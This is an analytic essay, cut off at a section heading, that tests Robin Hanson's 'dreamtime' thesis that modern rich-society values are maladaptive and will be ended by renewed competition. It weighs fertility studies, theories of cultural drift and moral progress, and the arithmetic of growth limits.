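# Are present human values a passing "dreamtime"? The forecast that competition will end them, and what follows for our loyalty to them

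## Stating the dreamtime thesis so that it can be tested

The economist Robin Hanson calls the present era the "dreamtime". He argues that people in today's rich societies can, for a time, hold wildly wrong beliefs and care about things that do nothing to help them leave descendants, and suffer little for either. He thinks their remote ancestors had no such latitude, and he expects that their remote descendants will have none. Hanson set out the idea in *This is the Dream Time*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, on 28 September 2009. He restated it in the *Introduction* and first chapters of *The Age of Em* (2016), a book mainly about a future economy of brain emulations, which are computer models that reproduce how particular human brains process signals.

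The English word "dreamtime" refers to the religions of Aboriginal Australians, such as the Jukurrpa of the Warlpiri people. According to The Conversation's *'Dreamtime' and 'The Dreaming'*, the Jukurrpa provides a moral code and rules for living with the land. Hanson borrowed the word very loosely, for its suggestion of sleep and illusion. A linguist who worked among the Warlpiri objects to that suggestion in The Conversation, because believers understand the Jukurrpa as daily reality, religion and Law.

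Hanson describes the values at stake in *The Age of Em*. He observes that people in rich nations care more about individualism, tolerance, pleasure, leisure and nature, while people in poor nations care more about conformity, security, religion, hard work and respect for authority. He thinks that growing wealth has moved whole populations towards the rich-nation values, and that an era of very low wages might move them back. In his view, the change is mostly people adapting to new circumstances rather than moral progress.

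### Three eras

Hanson compares human life across a very long span of time, starting with foragers, who lived by hunting and gathering in small groups, seldom met strangers, and had incomes near the subsistence level, which is just enough for a population to replace itself. A farming couple lives at subsistence if the harvest feeds them and enough children for two to grow up and farm in their turn. A run of bad harvests then shrinks the village, and a run of good ones enlarges it. Foragers believed many false things, but Hanson argues that their mistakes rarely hurt them much, because their habits and environment had had a very long time to fit each other.

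The present differs in nearly every respect. Income has grown faster than population, new knowledge arrives within a lifetime instead of over millennia, and trade and communication connect most of the world. In Hanson's picture, our distant descendants will have spread through space, redesigned their minds and bodies, and split into many local cultures. They will have made most of the discoveries worth making. Their population will have caught up with their wealth, so most will again live near subsistence, and their behaviour will again fit their surroundings. He adds that they will be "basically happy".

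| | Foragers | The industrial present | Distant descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical income | Near subsistence | Far above subsistence | Near subsistence |
| Growth and discovery | Very slow | Very fast | Slow, with little left to discover |
| Contact between cultures | Rare | Constant and worldwide | Rare, because of distance |
| Behaviour | Mostly adaptive | Often maladaptive | Mostly adaptive |

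How unusual the middle column looks depends on the measure. Hanson estimates in *The Age of Em* that the forager population doubled about every 250,000 years and the farming population about every thousand, whereas industrial output doubles about every fifteen. The industrial era also covers only about 0.01 per cent of the two million years since humans began to accumulate culture. It is less unusual when measured by births. Hanson estimates 20 billion births since 1750, 50 to 100 billion between the start of farming and 1750, and about the same number in the million years before farming. On those figures, between 9 and 17 per cent of everyone born so far was born in the industrial era, though Hanson writes "a few percent".

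The 2009 comparison leaves out farmers, who complicate it. In the book, Hanson dates the first misfit to farming, which changed the human environment faster than genes could follow, as industry now changes it faster than culture can follow. But he doesn't consider farmers dreamers. In an interview in The Generalist's *Modern meditations*, he says the hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures of the 1700s lived with poverty, war and famine, and so were under strong selection. The dreamtime proper therefore starts with industry, some two or three centuries ago.

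### Adaptive, maladaptive, selection pressure

A value is adaptive if holding it tends to give its holders more descendants or successors than their rivals have in the environment they live in. Wanting to keep one's baby fed and safe is one of the clearest examples. In a 2021 post, which Arjun Panickssery reprints in the collection *Our Motives*, Hanson equates adaptive behaviour with "stuff that gives us more descendants". The definition here adds successors because values also pass between people who are not kin, so a teacher with no children may have hundreds of successors.

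A maladaptive value lowers its holders' long-run share of descendants or successors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* gives an example of how an adaptive motive can become maladaptive when the environment changes. A liking for fatty food served people well when such food was scarce, but now that it is cheap and plentiful, the same liking helps to make them obese. The example fits the definition only so far as obesity leaves people with fewer descendants, and a habit can badly damage health in late middle age without doing that.

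That caveat matters for testing the thesis. According to *Hanging on to the Edges*, anyone who speaks of selection needs a clearly defined population, knowledge of who in it descends from whom, and a way to measure the traits in question. Biologists can meet these requirements for beetles in a jar, but they are hard to meet for a value such as tolerance. Anyone who calls tolerance maladaptive needs to specify whom its holders are being compared with and over how many generations.

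Selection pressure is how strongly differences in behaviour affect who or what survives and is copied. Suppose two restaurants have equally careless cooks. The one with thin margins closes within a year, while the one a millionaire keeps as a hobby may stay open for decades because it is under less pressure. Hanson claims, roughly, that most people in rich countries are now in the millionaire's position, with enough wealth to keep up behaviour that stronger selection would eliminate.

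Calling a behaviour adaptive or maladaptive is not a moral judgement. A warlord who kills his neighbours and fathers forty children has behaved adaptively, and a woman who gives up having a family to nurse lepers has behaved maladaptively, but nobody concludes that he was the better person. Plenty of adaptive values, such as love of one's children, are also good, but the biological term leaves the matter open. Hanson's prose sometimes makes this easy to forget. He writes of descendants who lament our habits, and of adaptation restoring a "clear-headed" relation between behaviour and reality, as though a person with few children were confused.

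### False beliefs and unhelpful values

That way of writing comes from treating two charges as one. Hanson accuses people today of "wildly false beliefs and non-adaptive values", but most of his causes and examples (he lists seven causes, from cushions of wealth to professional storytellers) concern the beliefs. People overrate their abilities, vote on passing impressions, and pay for medicine that at the margin does not make them healthier and for schooling that does not make them more productive. Only some of the examples are plainly about what people want, chiefly that they have far fewer children than they could afford.

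The two charges call for different replies. A false belief is a mistake by the believer's own standards, and better evidence should correct it, but a value that reduces one's descendants is not a mistake in that sense. A demographer may prefer to be childless while knowing precisely how that affects her share of the next century's population. Conversely, by Hanson's own account, foragers had many false beliefs and still behaved adaptively, so neither fault implies the other.

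Some cases, such as medicine, mix false beliefs with values. Hanson holds that people spend on doctors partly to show that they care. A family that buys a useless treatment because they think it works should change their minds when they learn the facts, but a family that buys it to show devotion may not. A workable test is to count as a value whatever a person would still act on once fully informed. By that test, better statistics would end a good deal of what Hanson calls dreaming, but probably not the preference for small families. Waking up is a fair image for losing a false belief but a poor one for losing a value, and this inquiry concerns only values.

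### Four claims

With the beliefs set aside, the thesis comes apart into four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Many values that people in rich societies now hold are maladaptive.
2. Wealth is what permits people to hold them.
3. Competition strong enough to punish maladaptive values will return.
4. That competition will then remove those values.

Hanson relies on low fertility to argue that present values are maladaptive, and in *The Age of Em* he calls it the most dramatic demonstration. He also claims that no earlier era was as maladaptive as ours, but the argument doesn't need this much larger claim. It needs only that people with characteristically modern values are losing ground to people without them.

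Whether wealth is responsible is less settled, even in Hanson's own writing. In 2009 he listed it as one of seven causes. Ten years later, *Dreamtime Social Games* summed up the old essay as arguing that people can act on non-adaptive ideas "because we are rich". In the 2021 post he added a mechanism he thought he had missed: humans judge their social rank by their absolute wealth, so almost everyone in a rich society behaves as only high-ranking people once did. Wealth protects people from the consequences of their errors in the first account, whereas in the second it causes the errors. Under either account, a return to poverty should make behavior adaptive again. But if the main cause is fast change, or skilled advertisers and storytellers, a poor society with plenty of both could stay maladaptive for a long time.

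Hanson's forecast that competition will return is conditional. He assumes that our descendants are free to go where they like, become what they like and have as many children as they like. He makes an exception for a future in which "strong central controls" prevent the outcome, which in the book means strong regulation by a government that spans the universe. A critic who expects such a government therefore does not contradict him. Given those freedoms, his case rests on limits to growth and on the existence of fast-growing minorities such as the Hutterites, a communal Christian sect with large families. He gives few dates. The 2009 essay looks as far as a million years ahead, which is too far to check directly. In the book, he guesses that brain emulations could arrive within about a century and push typical incomes down to near subsistence, so that version could be shown wrong much sooner.

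The return of competition would not automatically remove modern values. Values can persist under hard conditions if their holders find a way to support them or pass them on. Catholic monasteries demanded celibacy, which is as maladaptive as a value can be if one counts only offspring, but they lasted through many centuries of poverty, plague and war in Europe because they recruited other people's sons. Hanson has to show that modern values have no comparable way to survive, or that it will eventually stop working.

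The claims about the present can be tested against evidence from birth rates, surveys and history. The two about the future rest on models and analogy, and for that reason alone we should be less confident in them.

All four could be true whether the change is a calamity or a blessing. Towards the end of the 2009 essay, Hanson imagines the tragedies that distant descendants will write about "dreamtime advocates", people who saw the long adaptive ages coming, were horrified, and tried in vain to prevent them. These advocates accept every factual claim in the essay and differ from a contented observer only in how they judge the outcome. In the book, Hanson says his purpose is mainly to foresee "what will be, rather than what should be", though he hopes that insight into policy will follow. His remark that descendants will be happy is the closest he comes to a verdict, but it isn't one, because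 people can be happy in a world that has lost much of what mattered.

### What Hanson later changed

In September 2024, almost fifteen years after the essay, Hanson asked on his blog how he had come so close to his current view and still missed it. That view is a theory of cultural drift, meaning change in a culture's norms that selection is too weak to correct. He credited his younger self with noticing that cultural variety and selection pressure had both fallen sharply. But he said he had let the subject of delusions distract him and had not noticed that cultures were also changing faster from within. Because he was comparing three whole eras, he had thought little about how the present one might develop, and he had not considered how hard and painful it might be to raise selection pressures again and return to adaptive behaviour.

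These are substantial corrections. In the 2009 version, modern values are a fixed oddity that wealth allows for a while. If norms are drifting, the values of 2100 may be much more maladaptive than those of 2009, and a test on today's values would understate the problem. The admission about pain changes the tone of the forecast more than its content. The essay moves from rich clowns to stable eons in a few paragraphs, with almost nothing on the transition. If the transition involves generations of poverty and cultural collapse, that is a reason to dread it, but it doesn't make it more or less likely. Hanson was still working on the theory in October 2026, when he tried to reduce it to five slogans.

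Separating the forecast from any judgement on it leaves two independent questions of value. If competition will restore adaptive values, does that give anyone a reason to endorse them, that is, to judge them good or right to hold, rather than merely expect them? And if tolerance, small families and care for strangers could flourish only in a few unusually rich centuries, does that give the people who hold these values now less reason to do so?

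## Testing whether present values are maladaptive and whether wealth explains them

Those two questions of value arise only if many present values are maladaptive and wealth sustains them. To test the first claim, an investigator must choose what to count (genes, families or whole cultures), how many generations to wait before counting, and in which environment to compare a value's holders with their rivals. She then asks whether the holders leave a smaller share of later generations than their rivals do, and whether holding the value causes the difference.

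### Counting what, for how long, and where

The same two couples can rank differently depending on what an investigator counts. Suppose one couple has two children and puts both through university, while their neighbours have five and put none through. An investigator who counts grandchildren will probably find the neighbours ahead. One who counts income will favour the first couple, and so may one who counts how many others on the street adopt each couple's way of life.

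Scholars of fertility split over this choice. *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*, a paper on why people take up and give up contraception, distinguishes behavioural ecologists, who ask how a practice affects the reproduction of the person who adopts it, from researchers who study cultural evolution, who ask how well the practice spreads from person to person. Contraception can reduce its users' reproduction and still spread very well. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* includes a table of evolutionary hypotheses that shows whether each one treats low fertility as adaptive, and at what level. One hypothesis, which treats low fertility as maladaptive for the individual, is that contraception separated sex from childbearing before natural selection could adjust people's desires.

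Counting descendants over more generations can also change the answer. In 2019 the economists Galor and Klemp reconstructed the genealogy of nearly half a million people in Quebec between 1608 and 1800. People with the highest fecundity, the biological capacity to have children, had the most children, but moderately fecund people had the most descendants after several generations.

She can also go wrong by counting descendants on a fixed date, because a shrinking family line that has children earlier can look larger on that date even though it is shrinking faster. Suppose two lines both have 1.6 children per couple, one at age 25 and the other at 30. Each generation is then four-fifths the size of the last. After 150 years the early line has gone through six generations and is at 26 per cent of its original size, while the late line has gone through five and is at 33 per cent. Yet someone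 who counted great-grandchildren after 80 years would have found the early line far ahead, because the late line had not yet had any.

The environment matters at least as much. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* gives evidence from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland of a trade-off between the number of children a woman had and how well those children reproduced. *Parents face quantity-quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* finds that the effect of parents' resources on their children's reproduction changed substantially over time in a country where genealogists can trace families across two centuries. Having fewer children may have served a farm family well when food was scarce, but might leave it with fewer descendants when nearly every child survives.

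The claim that present values are maladaptive can be tested with ordinary evidence once someone specifies the unit, the period and the environment. Without these, a sceptic can fairly object that the term is empty, since there is no agreed measure of a culture's success. It could be headcount, happiness or the spread of the culture's ideas. Hanson answers that people are biological, and that a lineage whose behaviour is not adaptive soon ceases to exist, along with whatever its members wanted for it. That gives people a reason to count lineages if their hopes depend on one. But a woman who wants strangers to be free of malaria in a century needs people to continue her work more than she needs grandchildren.

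### Fewer children, richer children

Low fertility is Hanson's main example, and researchers have put it through something close to the full test. The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life if current birth rates held. A population with low mortality needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself. According to Kravdal's *Should we be concerned about low fertility?*, the rate is below 1.8 in almost all high-income countries. In 2024 it was 1.47 in Denmark, 1.44 in Norway and 1.25 in Finland. At Finland's rate, each generation is about 60 per cent as large as the one before.

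These averages do not by themselves show that any value is maladaptive, because selection depends on differences in fertility between people with different values. If everyone in Finland had 1.25 children regardless of their values, the population would shrink, but no value would become less common relative to the others. Testing whether a value is maladaptive requires comparing the values of people who have few children with those of people who have more.

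A test also needs to cover several generations, because small families might leave more descendants in the long run. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* explains why modern conditions favour investing more in fewer children. Children no longer support themselves through work, relatives who might help live far away, and skilled jobs reward long schooling. Many evolutionary demographers have argued that a family which concentrates its money in this way could build up enough advantage to have more descendants eventually. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan instead proposed that people evolved to strive for wealth and status because these once reliably led to more surviving children, and that they still strive for them even though this is no longer so. For a long time behavioural ecologists mostly assumed that people in industrial societies were not maximising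 their descendants, as *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* acknowledges, and did little to check.

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, studied 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. They could trace 96 per cent of the original births. They recorded the size and social class of the families these people came from, and used Swedish registers to follow all their descendants to the end of 2009. By then nearly all of the cohort's children and grandchildren had been born, and great-grandchildren were being born.

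Small families did bring higher status. People from families with one or two children had school marks a third of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread) higher than people from families with seven or more. Their incomes were a fifth higher, and they were much more likely to go to university. The advantage was largest in families that were already well off, and it shrank with each generation. The size of the family that cohort members grew up in explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in their own education, 1.1 per cent in their children's and 0.3 per cent in their grandchildren's.

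Children from smaller families did not go on to have more descendants, and neither did their children. Goodman and colleagues estimated each cohort member's long-term fitness by counting their living descendants, adding the children those descendants could still expect at 2009 birth rates, and weighting the total by relatedness (a half for a child, a quarter for a grandchild, and so on). Fitness rose linearly with the number of children a person had, even among those with the most children, and in richer and poorer families alike. The full estimate correlated at 0.84 with the number of children and at 0.97 with the number of grandchildren. The average cohort member had 1.7 children, far fewer than the number that would have left the most descendants.

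The result is strong evidence against the long game, but it comes from one generation in one part of one country, and the estimate assumes that 2009 birth rates will continue. In 1999 the anthropologists James Boone and Karen Kessler argued that the status gained by having fewer children might make up for the loss during rare disasters, when the poor die in greater numbers. Sweden had no famine or invasion during the decades studied, so the data cannot rule this out.

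In the Swedish data, people who grew up in families of seven or more had hardly more children than people from families of one or two. The gap was 0.05 standard deviations, with a margin of error that includes zero, and higher mortality in large families accounts for part of this. The finding poses a problem for Hanson, because if large families do not pass on a wish for large families, differences in birth rates will do little to change what a population values. But family sizes had fallen steeply across the country, from 3.2 children among the cohort's parents to 1.7 in the cohort, and this general fall may have outweighed what parents taught.

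Newer work supports the Swedish study on the main question. In a genetic analysis of Finnish family trees, Bolund (2017) found that the inherited tendencies to have more children and to have more grandchildren correlated at 0.79 to 0.92. The correlation tended to be lower after birth and death rates fell, so having more children may have become a less reliable way to get more grandchildren, but it stayed far from the reversal that the long game requires. According to *When parental care hurts*, a 2025 review, evolutionary social scientists "now largely agree" that modern parenting is maladaptive, because parents now spend so much on each child and have so few.

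It is harder to say which of people's values determined how many children they had. *Two universal pathways in demographic transition* (2026) links fertility below replacement with later childbearing, fewer marriages, women's economic independence and the pursuit of education and self-realisation. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* adds city life, contraception and a weaker motivation to have children. Several of these factors are circumstances rather than values. *The Race for Elite Destinations* (2026), an economic model of South Korean families, separates the two. In the model, births are low because of competition over schooling, which was about equally fierce for people born in 1970–75 and in 1976–81. The further fall between these cohorts in the model is largely due to parents putting 13 per cent less weight on having children. That change alone lowered family size by 0.043 of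 a child, out of a total drop of about 0.07.

If the model is right, much of Korea's low fertility comes from parents who badly want their children to do well compared with other people's children. That wish is very old, and it presumably served their ancestors. On this account, it now leaves people with fewer descendants because the environment has changed, whereas Hanson often writes as though modern people had taken up strange new values.

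So the first claim holds for the preference for a small, well-provided family, at least in the one rich country where anyone has followed the descendants this far. Hanson's essay gives no comparable figures for tolerance, leisure or concern for strangers.

### Values that win converts

People learn values from their parents (vertical transmission) and also from peers, teachers and the media (horizontal transmission), so a value can spread horizontally even if the people who hold it have few children.

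Suppose a town has 1,000 people with a modern value, who average 1.6 children per couple, and 1,000 traditional people, who average 2.4. If all the children keep their parents' values, the next generation has 800 modern and 1,200 traditional people, and the modern share drops from 50 to 40 per cent. If instead a quarter of the traditional children pick up the modern value at school, the next generation has 1,100 modern and 900 traditional people. If these rates hold, the modern share climbs towards 75 per cent, even though modern couples have fewer children.

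Hanson replies to this sort of case in *On Evolved Values* (2021). He imagines someone whose actions are making the colour purple more common. He argues that this doesn't make the person an evolutionary success, because purple spreads only through a package of other things, such as the person's genes, habits and institutions. If wider use of purple doesn't help the rest of the package reproduce, and the rest is losing to its rivals, purple will stop spreading once the package has shrunk far enough.

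In the imaginary town he is right. The traditional families lose a quarter of their children to the modern value, so each traditional generation is 90 per cent as large as the last. Before long the modern value is dominant, but the whole town is shrinking by about 10 per cent a generation. A neighbouring town whose children kept the traditional value would overtake it.

If only a tenth of traditional children convert, however, the traditional population grows by 8 per cent a generation, and the modern share settles at about 30 per cent. Modern people never replace themselves, but the value lasts as long as converts keep coming, much as monastic celibacy did. Hanson's argument shows that such a value cannot take over everything, but not that it must disappear. He can answer that the traditional families who lose the fewest children will come to outnumber the rest, until there are no more converts.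 Whether that happens depends on how well high-fertility groups retain their children.

Some of the values that Hanson thinks are losing may also be adaptive as part of a package. He allows that selection may act on whole communities that reproduce as units, and says this would not much change his conclusion, since such communities would still come to value their own reproduction. But it can change whether a particular value counts as adaptive. A celibate priest leaves no children. If his work leads his parishioners to have more children and to keep them in the church, his celibacy may be adaptive as part of the community's package of values. The same could be true of a childless midwife. Testing this would require comparing communities with and without such people, which is much harder than counting someone's grandchildren.

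### What wealth explains

The second claim is that wealth allows people to hold maladaptive values. The cushion of wealth in *This is the Dream Time* explains why nothing stops them, but not why so many people err in the same direction. A rich couple could just as easily err the other way, by having too many children.

Hanson's point about signalling does suggest which way wealth would shift values. He argues that our ancestors could store few physical goods from good times for bad ones, so their best investments in a good year were allies and a reputation. People therefore evolved to devote more to leisure, medicine, charity, morals and patriotism when life is easy, and by ancestral standards it has been easy for the whole industrial era. This would explain why rich societies care more about strangers, and why they might care less if times turned bad.

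The other causes on Hanson's list have less to do with money. New knowledge arrives so fast that people hesitate to call anything impossible. Habits of showing off that once did little harm no longer fit the world people live in. People now have to use abstract thought, which he believes evolved largely for making a good impression, on large and distant problems. Ancestral foragers let down their guard for music and stories on rare, safe evenings round a fire, but modern people live among drugs, songs and screens all day. Professional writers and advertisers are far more persuasive than anyone in a forager band.

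Of Hanson's seven causes, only the cushion and the good-times response would end directly if income fell. Hanson did not weight the causes, so nobody can say how much of the present pattern depends on wealth.

Hanson has since put more emphasis on his 2021 idea that people mistake wealth for rank. In *Morally Full Of Ourselves* he considers it alongside two other possibilities, that culture is drifting at random or that people are returning to forager habits. He suggests that high-ranking people in the past could reasonably delay having children while they tried to rise further, since a man who became king could have a great many. They also set and enforced morals for their whole communities, while ordinary villagers did so only among the people around them. If nearly everyone now feels like a lord, then small families, long schooling, wider moral circles and constant moral campaigning would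 all have one cause. Hanson supports this idea by pointing to the number of trends it would explain and the opinions of several AI language models, but neither is a test of it.

Sweden offers a partial test. If feeling rich made people postpone children, one would expect the richest to have the fewest. That used to be roughly the pattern there, but according to N-IUSSP, the online magazine of an international union of population researchers, the link between income and fertility has turned positive in more recent generations. For women the timing depends on the measure. If one counts only earnings from work, and leaves out parental leave and child allowances, the link turns positive only for those born in the 1970s. *More Babies for the Rich*, a commentary from the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, describes the same shift, with better-off and better-educated Swedes now the most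 likely to have children. N-IUSSP suggests that children may be becoming a luxury because of their cost.

Hanson could reply that even poor Swedes are rich by historical standards, so they all already feel like lords. That would reconcile his theory with the Swedish figures, but we could then learn very little about it from income differences within a rich country. Wealth is probably necessary for the present pattern, since it pays for long schooling, pensions and safe childbirth. But the Swedish figures suggest that once a society is rich, more money need not lead to fewer children.

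### Cultural drift

Hanson's later theory replaces the list of causes with four quantities: variety, selection pressure, the rate of environmental change and internal drift. In *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, an interview transcript, he describes to the blogger Ivan a space with thousands of dimensions in which each point is a possible culture. Cultures grow and multiply in one region of the space, and shrink and die outside it. The region moves as the environment changes. A population of cultures survives if enough of its points keep up with the region, which Hanson thinks depends on the four quantities.

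| | What it measures | Around 1700, according to Hanson | Now, according to Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | How many separate cultures there are | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, about a thousand people in each | One or two hundred nations under a single elite culture |
| Selection pressure | How much worse badly adapted cultures do | War, famine and disease finished them off | Cultures hardly ever die; birth rates are the main pressure left |
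| Environmental change | How fast the good region moves | World economy doubles in about a thousand years | World economy doubles in under twenty years |
| Internal drift | How fast cultures wander by themselves | Too slow for one generation to notice | Fast, because people admire those who campaign for change |

He compares the process to driving, where a slow car on a straight road in daylight stays on the road but a fast car on a winding road in fog runs off it.

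The theory applies only to habits that people have to share. Business methods and gadgets still evolve quickly, because one firm can try something and others can copy it. Norms about marriage, schooling or what money may buy are different because a society enforces them on everyone. Hanson's example is payment for organs, which only Iran allows. No town can try it alone, so people learn little about whether the ban is a good idea. He thinks selection between groups matters more than selection within them. As evidence, he cites the patterns that small, fragmented habitats such as reefs and rivers have produced more of today's species than large ones, and that industries with many small firms innovate more than those with a few giants. When Ivan asked how big the effect was in biology, Hanson said it was "substantial" but gave no figure.

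The direction of all four changes is hard to dispute, but how dangerous they are together is much less clear, because nobody knows where the danger point lies. The figure for 1700 also exaggerates the number of separate experiments. Neighbouring villages often shared a church, a landlord, a staple crop and a set of marriage rules, so if one had a bad rule, the next probably had it too. Practices also spread between cultures. Ivan pointed out that the finance departments of different companies may learn more from each other than from the engineers in their own company, and Hanson agreed that the scale at which people can vary differs from one behaviour to another.

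In the drift theory, wealth is only part of the explanation and acts mainly by weakening selection. In the 2009 essay, a fall in income simply restores adaptation. Under the drift theory, hardship would strengthen selection, but there would still be only one dominant culture to select from, and it might collapse before anyone found a better one. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, the essay that Ivan wrote after the interview, accepts that the present culture is badly adapted but describes Hanson's economic models of what comes next as too weak to support confident forecasts.

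### Two theories on which present values fit

The historian Ian Morris argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that present values suit present conditions. He thinks the way a society captures energy limits which kinds of society can work, and those kinds then favour certain values. Foragers tended to prize equality and tolerate a good deal of violence. Farmers accepted kings, masters and the rule of men over women. People who live on fossil fuels want political equality and equality between the sexes, and they tolerate very little violence. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, replying to Morris, distinguishes the values people hold from those they ought to hold.

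Gowdy (2021), in *Hunter Gatherers and the Crisis of Civilization*, likewise holds that values are "shaped by the way we make a living", but he draws a hopeful lesson from foragers, that greed and hierarchy are not fixed in human nature. Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, argue that societies before farming varied a great deal, and that the small, mobile, egalitarian band is a poor model for all of them. This is a weakness for any theory that starts from a single forager way of life, and it calls for the same caution about Hanson's suggestion that modern people may be going back to forager habits.

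Morris and Hanson disagree less than they seem to, because they mean different things when they say that values fit an era. Morris means that societies which hold them do well with the energy they have, and Hanson means that the people who hold them leave descendants. Equality and long schooling could make a country rich and lead poorer countries to imitate it, while its own families shrink. If wealth lasts, Morris's theory implies that present values will last too, whereas Hanson expects their holders to slowly lose ground even then. If energy became as scarce as it was for farmers, both would expect hierarchy to return. The Gulf monarchies are one difficulty for Morris, because they use enormous amounts of energy and remain hierarchical.

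In their 2018 book *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell explain inclusive morality, which extends concern beyond one's own group, mainly by the absence of threat. The philosophers Brownstein and Kelly, in a review with the same title, call the book's central idea the adaptive plasticity model. Water fleas grow armour only if they sense predators while they are developing. Buchanan and Powell think hostility to outsiders similarly develops when people meet signs once associated with attack, exploitation, competition for resources or infection by other groups. Where such signs are absent, hostility stays dormant and inclusive values can spread. Buchanan and Powell use this model to argue against conservative writers who think human groupishness sets a fixed limit on how far concern can extend.

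On this theory, tolerance is the normal human response to safety, not a delusion. The theory doesn't address whether tolerant people leave fewer descendants. It implies that inclusive values will last if wealth lasts and people feel safe, but that feeling safe matters more than being wealthy. A rich country could turn hostile if its politicians persuaded voters that foreigners threaten them, and a country that grew poorer without blaming outsiders might stay tolerant. Brownstein and Kelly expect climate change to be a severe test, because it may bring both real hardship and a strong impression of threat. They also think that cultural evolution assembled, over thousands of generations, the institutions that made recent moral change possible, and that Buchanan and Powell dismiss it too quickly.

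The best-known survey evidence on these questions comes from the political scientist Ronald Inglehart. In polls in Western Europe from 1970 onwards, people who had grown up in the prosperous years after the war were more likely than their elders to rank free speech and a say in government above order and stable prices, and they continued to do so as they aged. When inflation rose, every age group temporarily gave more priority to order and prices. After the Soviet economy collapsed, answers to the World Values Survey in Russia and several neighbouring countries showed more concern with survival.

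These surveys suggest that upbringing fixes much of what people value, but that insecurity can still change their values within a few years. The Russian case fits Buchanan and Powell's account better than Morris's, since Russians were still burning fossil fuels after 1991, though Morris meant his theory to explain changes over millennia, not a single decade. The case also raises a problem for Hanson. If hardship can change the values of living people, then people in a poorer future might lose their liberal values without any lineage dying out, and might regain them when conditions improved. Selection would have little to do with either change. Surveys can't show whether any of these values is maladaptive, however, because they record what people say and not how many descendants those people leave.

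### Common misuses of the word

Many people use "maladaptive" for any trend they dislike. Ivan's essay, summarising the drift theory, names falling birth rates as the clearest symptom and adds that mental illness, drug addiction and loneliness may be others. Loneliness is bad for the lonely whether or not it leaves them with fewer descendants, and no one has shown how large that effect is. People also overlook maladaptive choices they approve of. A father who has two children and sees both graduate has succeeded by almost everyone's standards, but on the Swedish evidence his choice was maladaptive.

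A value's age also doesn't show whether it is adaptive. Korean parents who ruin themselves paying school fees are acting on an ancient ambition, and washing one's hands before delivering a baby is a new habit that has saved many lineages.

A value can also accompany low fertility without causing it. If tolerant people have fewer children, that doesn't show that tolerance is maladaptive, because long schooling may produce both. To test whether it is, a researcher would need to compare tolerant and intolerant people who had the same schooling, follow their families for several generations, and count the people outside those families whom the tolerant had won over to their values.

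## Estimating whether competition will restore adaptive values

Birth records can show who left descendants over the last century, but not whether competition will restore adaptive values over the next few centuries. Hanson argues that it will, starting from a limit to economic growth that he can establish fairly firmly. His further claims about population and values are much easier to dispute.

### Growth must end

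In *This is the Dream Time*, Hanson supposes that income doubles only once a century, far more slowly than it does now. Over a million years, income would double 10,000 times, growing by a factor of about 10^3010 (Hanson rounds to 10^3000). Our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms, so even if people used every one, each atom would have to yield about 10^2940 times the income of the whole world today.

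The limit is much nearer than a million years. At one doubling a century, income would reach 10^70 times its present level after about 233 doublings, or some 23,000 years. At the fifteen-year doubling time that Hanson estimates for the industrial era, it would take about 3,500 years. A song or a mathematical proof may add to income without using up atoms, but people need matter and energy to make, store and enjoy it. For income to keep doubling, the value people got from each atom would therefore have to rise without limit. The arithmetic allows growth that keeps slowing, but it rules out steady doubling.

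It doesn't follow that anyone will be poor. If income and population both stopped growing tomorrow, people could stay as rich as they are now. Income per person falls only if population keeps growing after income has stopped, so Hanson needs something like Thomas Malthus's 1798 argument. As ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) summarises it, resources grow linearly and population grows exponentially, so population must eventually outgrow resources. But population in rich countries no longer grows that way. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blogger's reply to an essay on competition discussed below, points out that in a world of fixed technology, scarcity would return only if fertility were above two children per woman. If it stayed below two, there would be more for each person.

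Population faces the same physical limit as income. A group of 400,000 that doubled every 20 years would outnumber the atoms in the galaxy in about 4,300 years, so every group must eventually stop growing. Hanson's forecast of subsistence is right if poverty stops the growth, but people can stay rich if a government or a shared norm stops it earlier. One reader who commented on the 2009 essay expected rulers to restrict reproduction wherever it starts to cause problems. He imagined some parts of the universe at subsistence and others full of creatures with no urge to reproduce. Hanson makes an exception for strong central controls, which applies if rulers restrict reproduction everywhere. If only some do, the crowded regions will have more people to send abroad, and the others will need a way to keep them out.

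### A small group that keeps doubling

Hanson argues that low average fertility doesn't matter if some minority grows fast. In 2009 he named the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons. Suppose that a group of 400,000 people doubles every 20 years while the rest of the world stays at 8.2 billion. The group must grow 20,500-fold to match the rest of the world, which takes about 14.3 doublings, or about 286 years.

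The Amish, a Christian group in North America who restrict their use of modern technology, come close to these figures. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, which estimates their population every year, put it at about 178,000 in 2000 and 401,000 in 2024. At that rate the population doubles every 20.5 years and would reach 8.2 billion in about 293 years. If the rest of the world's population declined by a fifth every 30 years, the two populations would be equal after about 240 years, at roughly 1.4 billion each.

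Slower growth would only delay the outcome. If the Amish took 40 years to double instead of 20, they would need about 570 years, and Hanson is forecasting over much longer periods. The outcome changes only if the group's birth rate falls to everyone else's. Something like this has been happening to groups that Hanson named. Hutterite women averaged about ten children in the middle of the twentieth century, and later generations have had far fewer. In Utah, where a large share of the population is Mormon, the total fertility rate fell from about 2.6 in 2008 to about 1.8 in 2023. Many people in Utah are not Mormons, so the state's rate is only a rough guide to Mormon fertility, but it hardly suggests a group that will outgrow the economy.

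The Amish are a better example, partly because they keep more to themselves. But they also rely on people who live differently. Amish children usually leave school at about fourteen, and the Amish go to doctors who studied until nearly thirty. They are also pacifists protected by other people's military service. This works when only about one American in 850 is Amish. If they were half the population, many of them would have to become surgeons, engineers and soldiers, and people with long schooling tend to have small families almost everywhere. The extrapolation assumes that a group can grow 20,000-fold without changing its way of life.

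### Counting the people who leave

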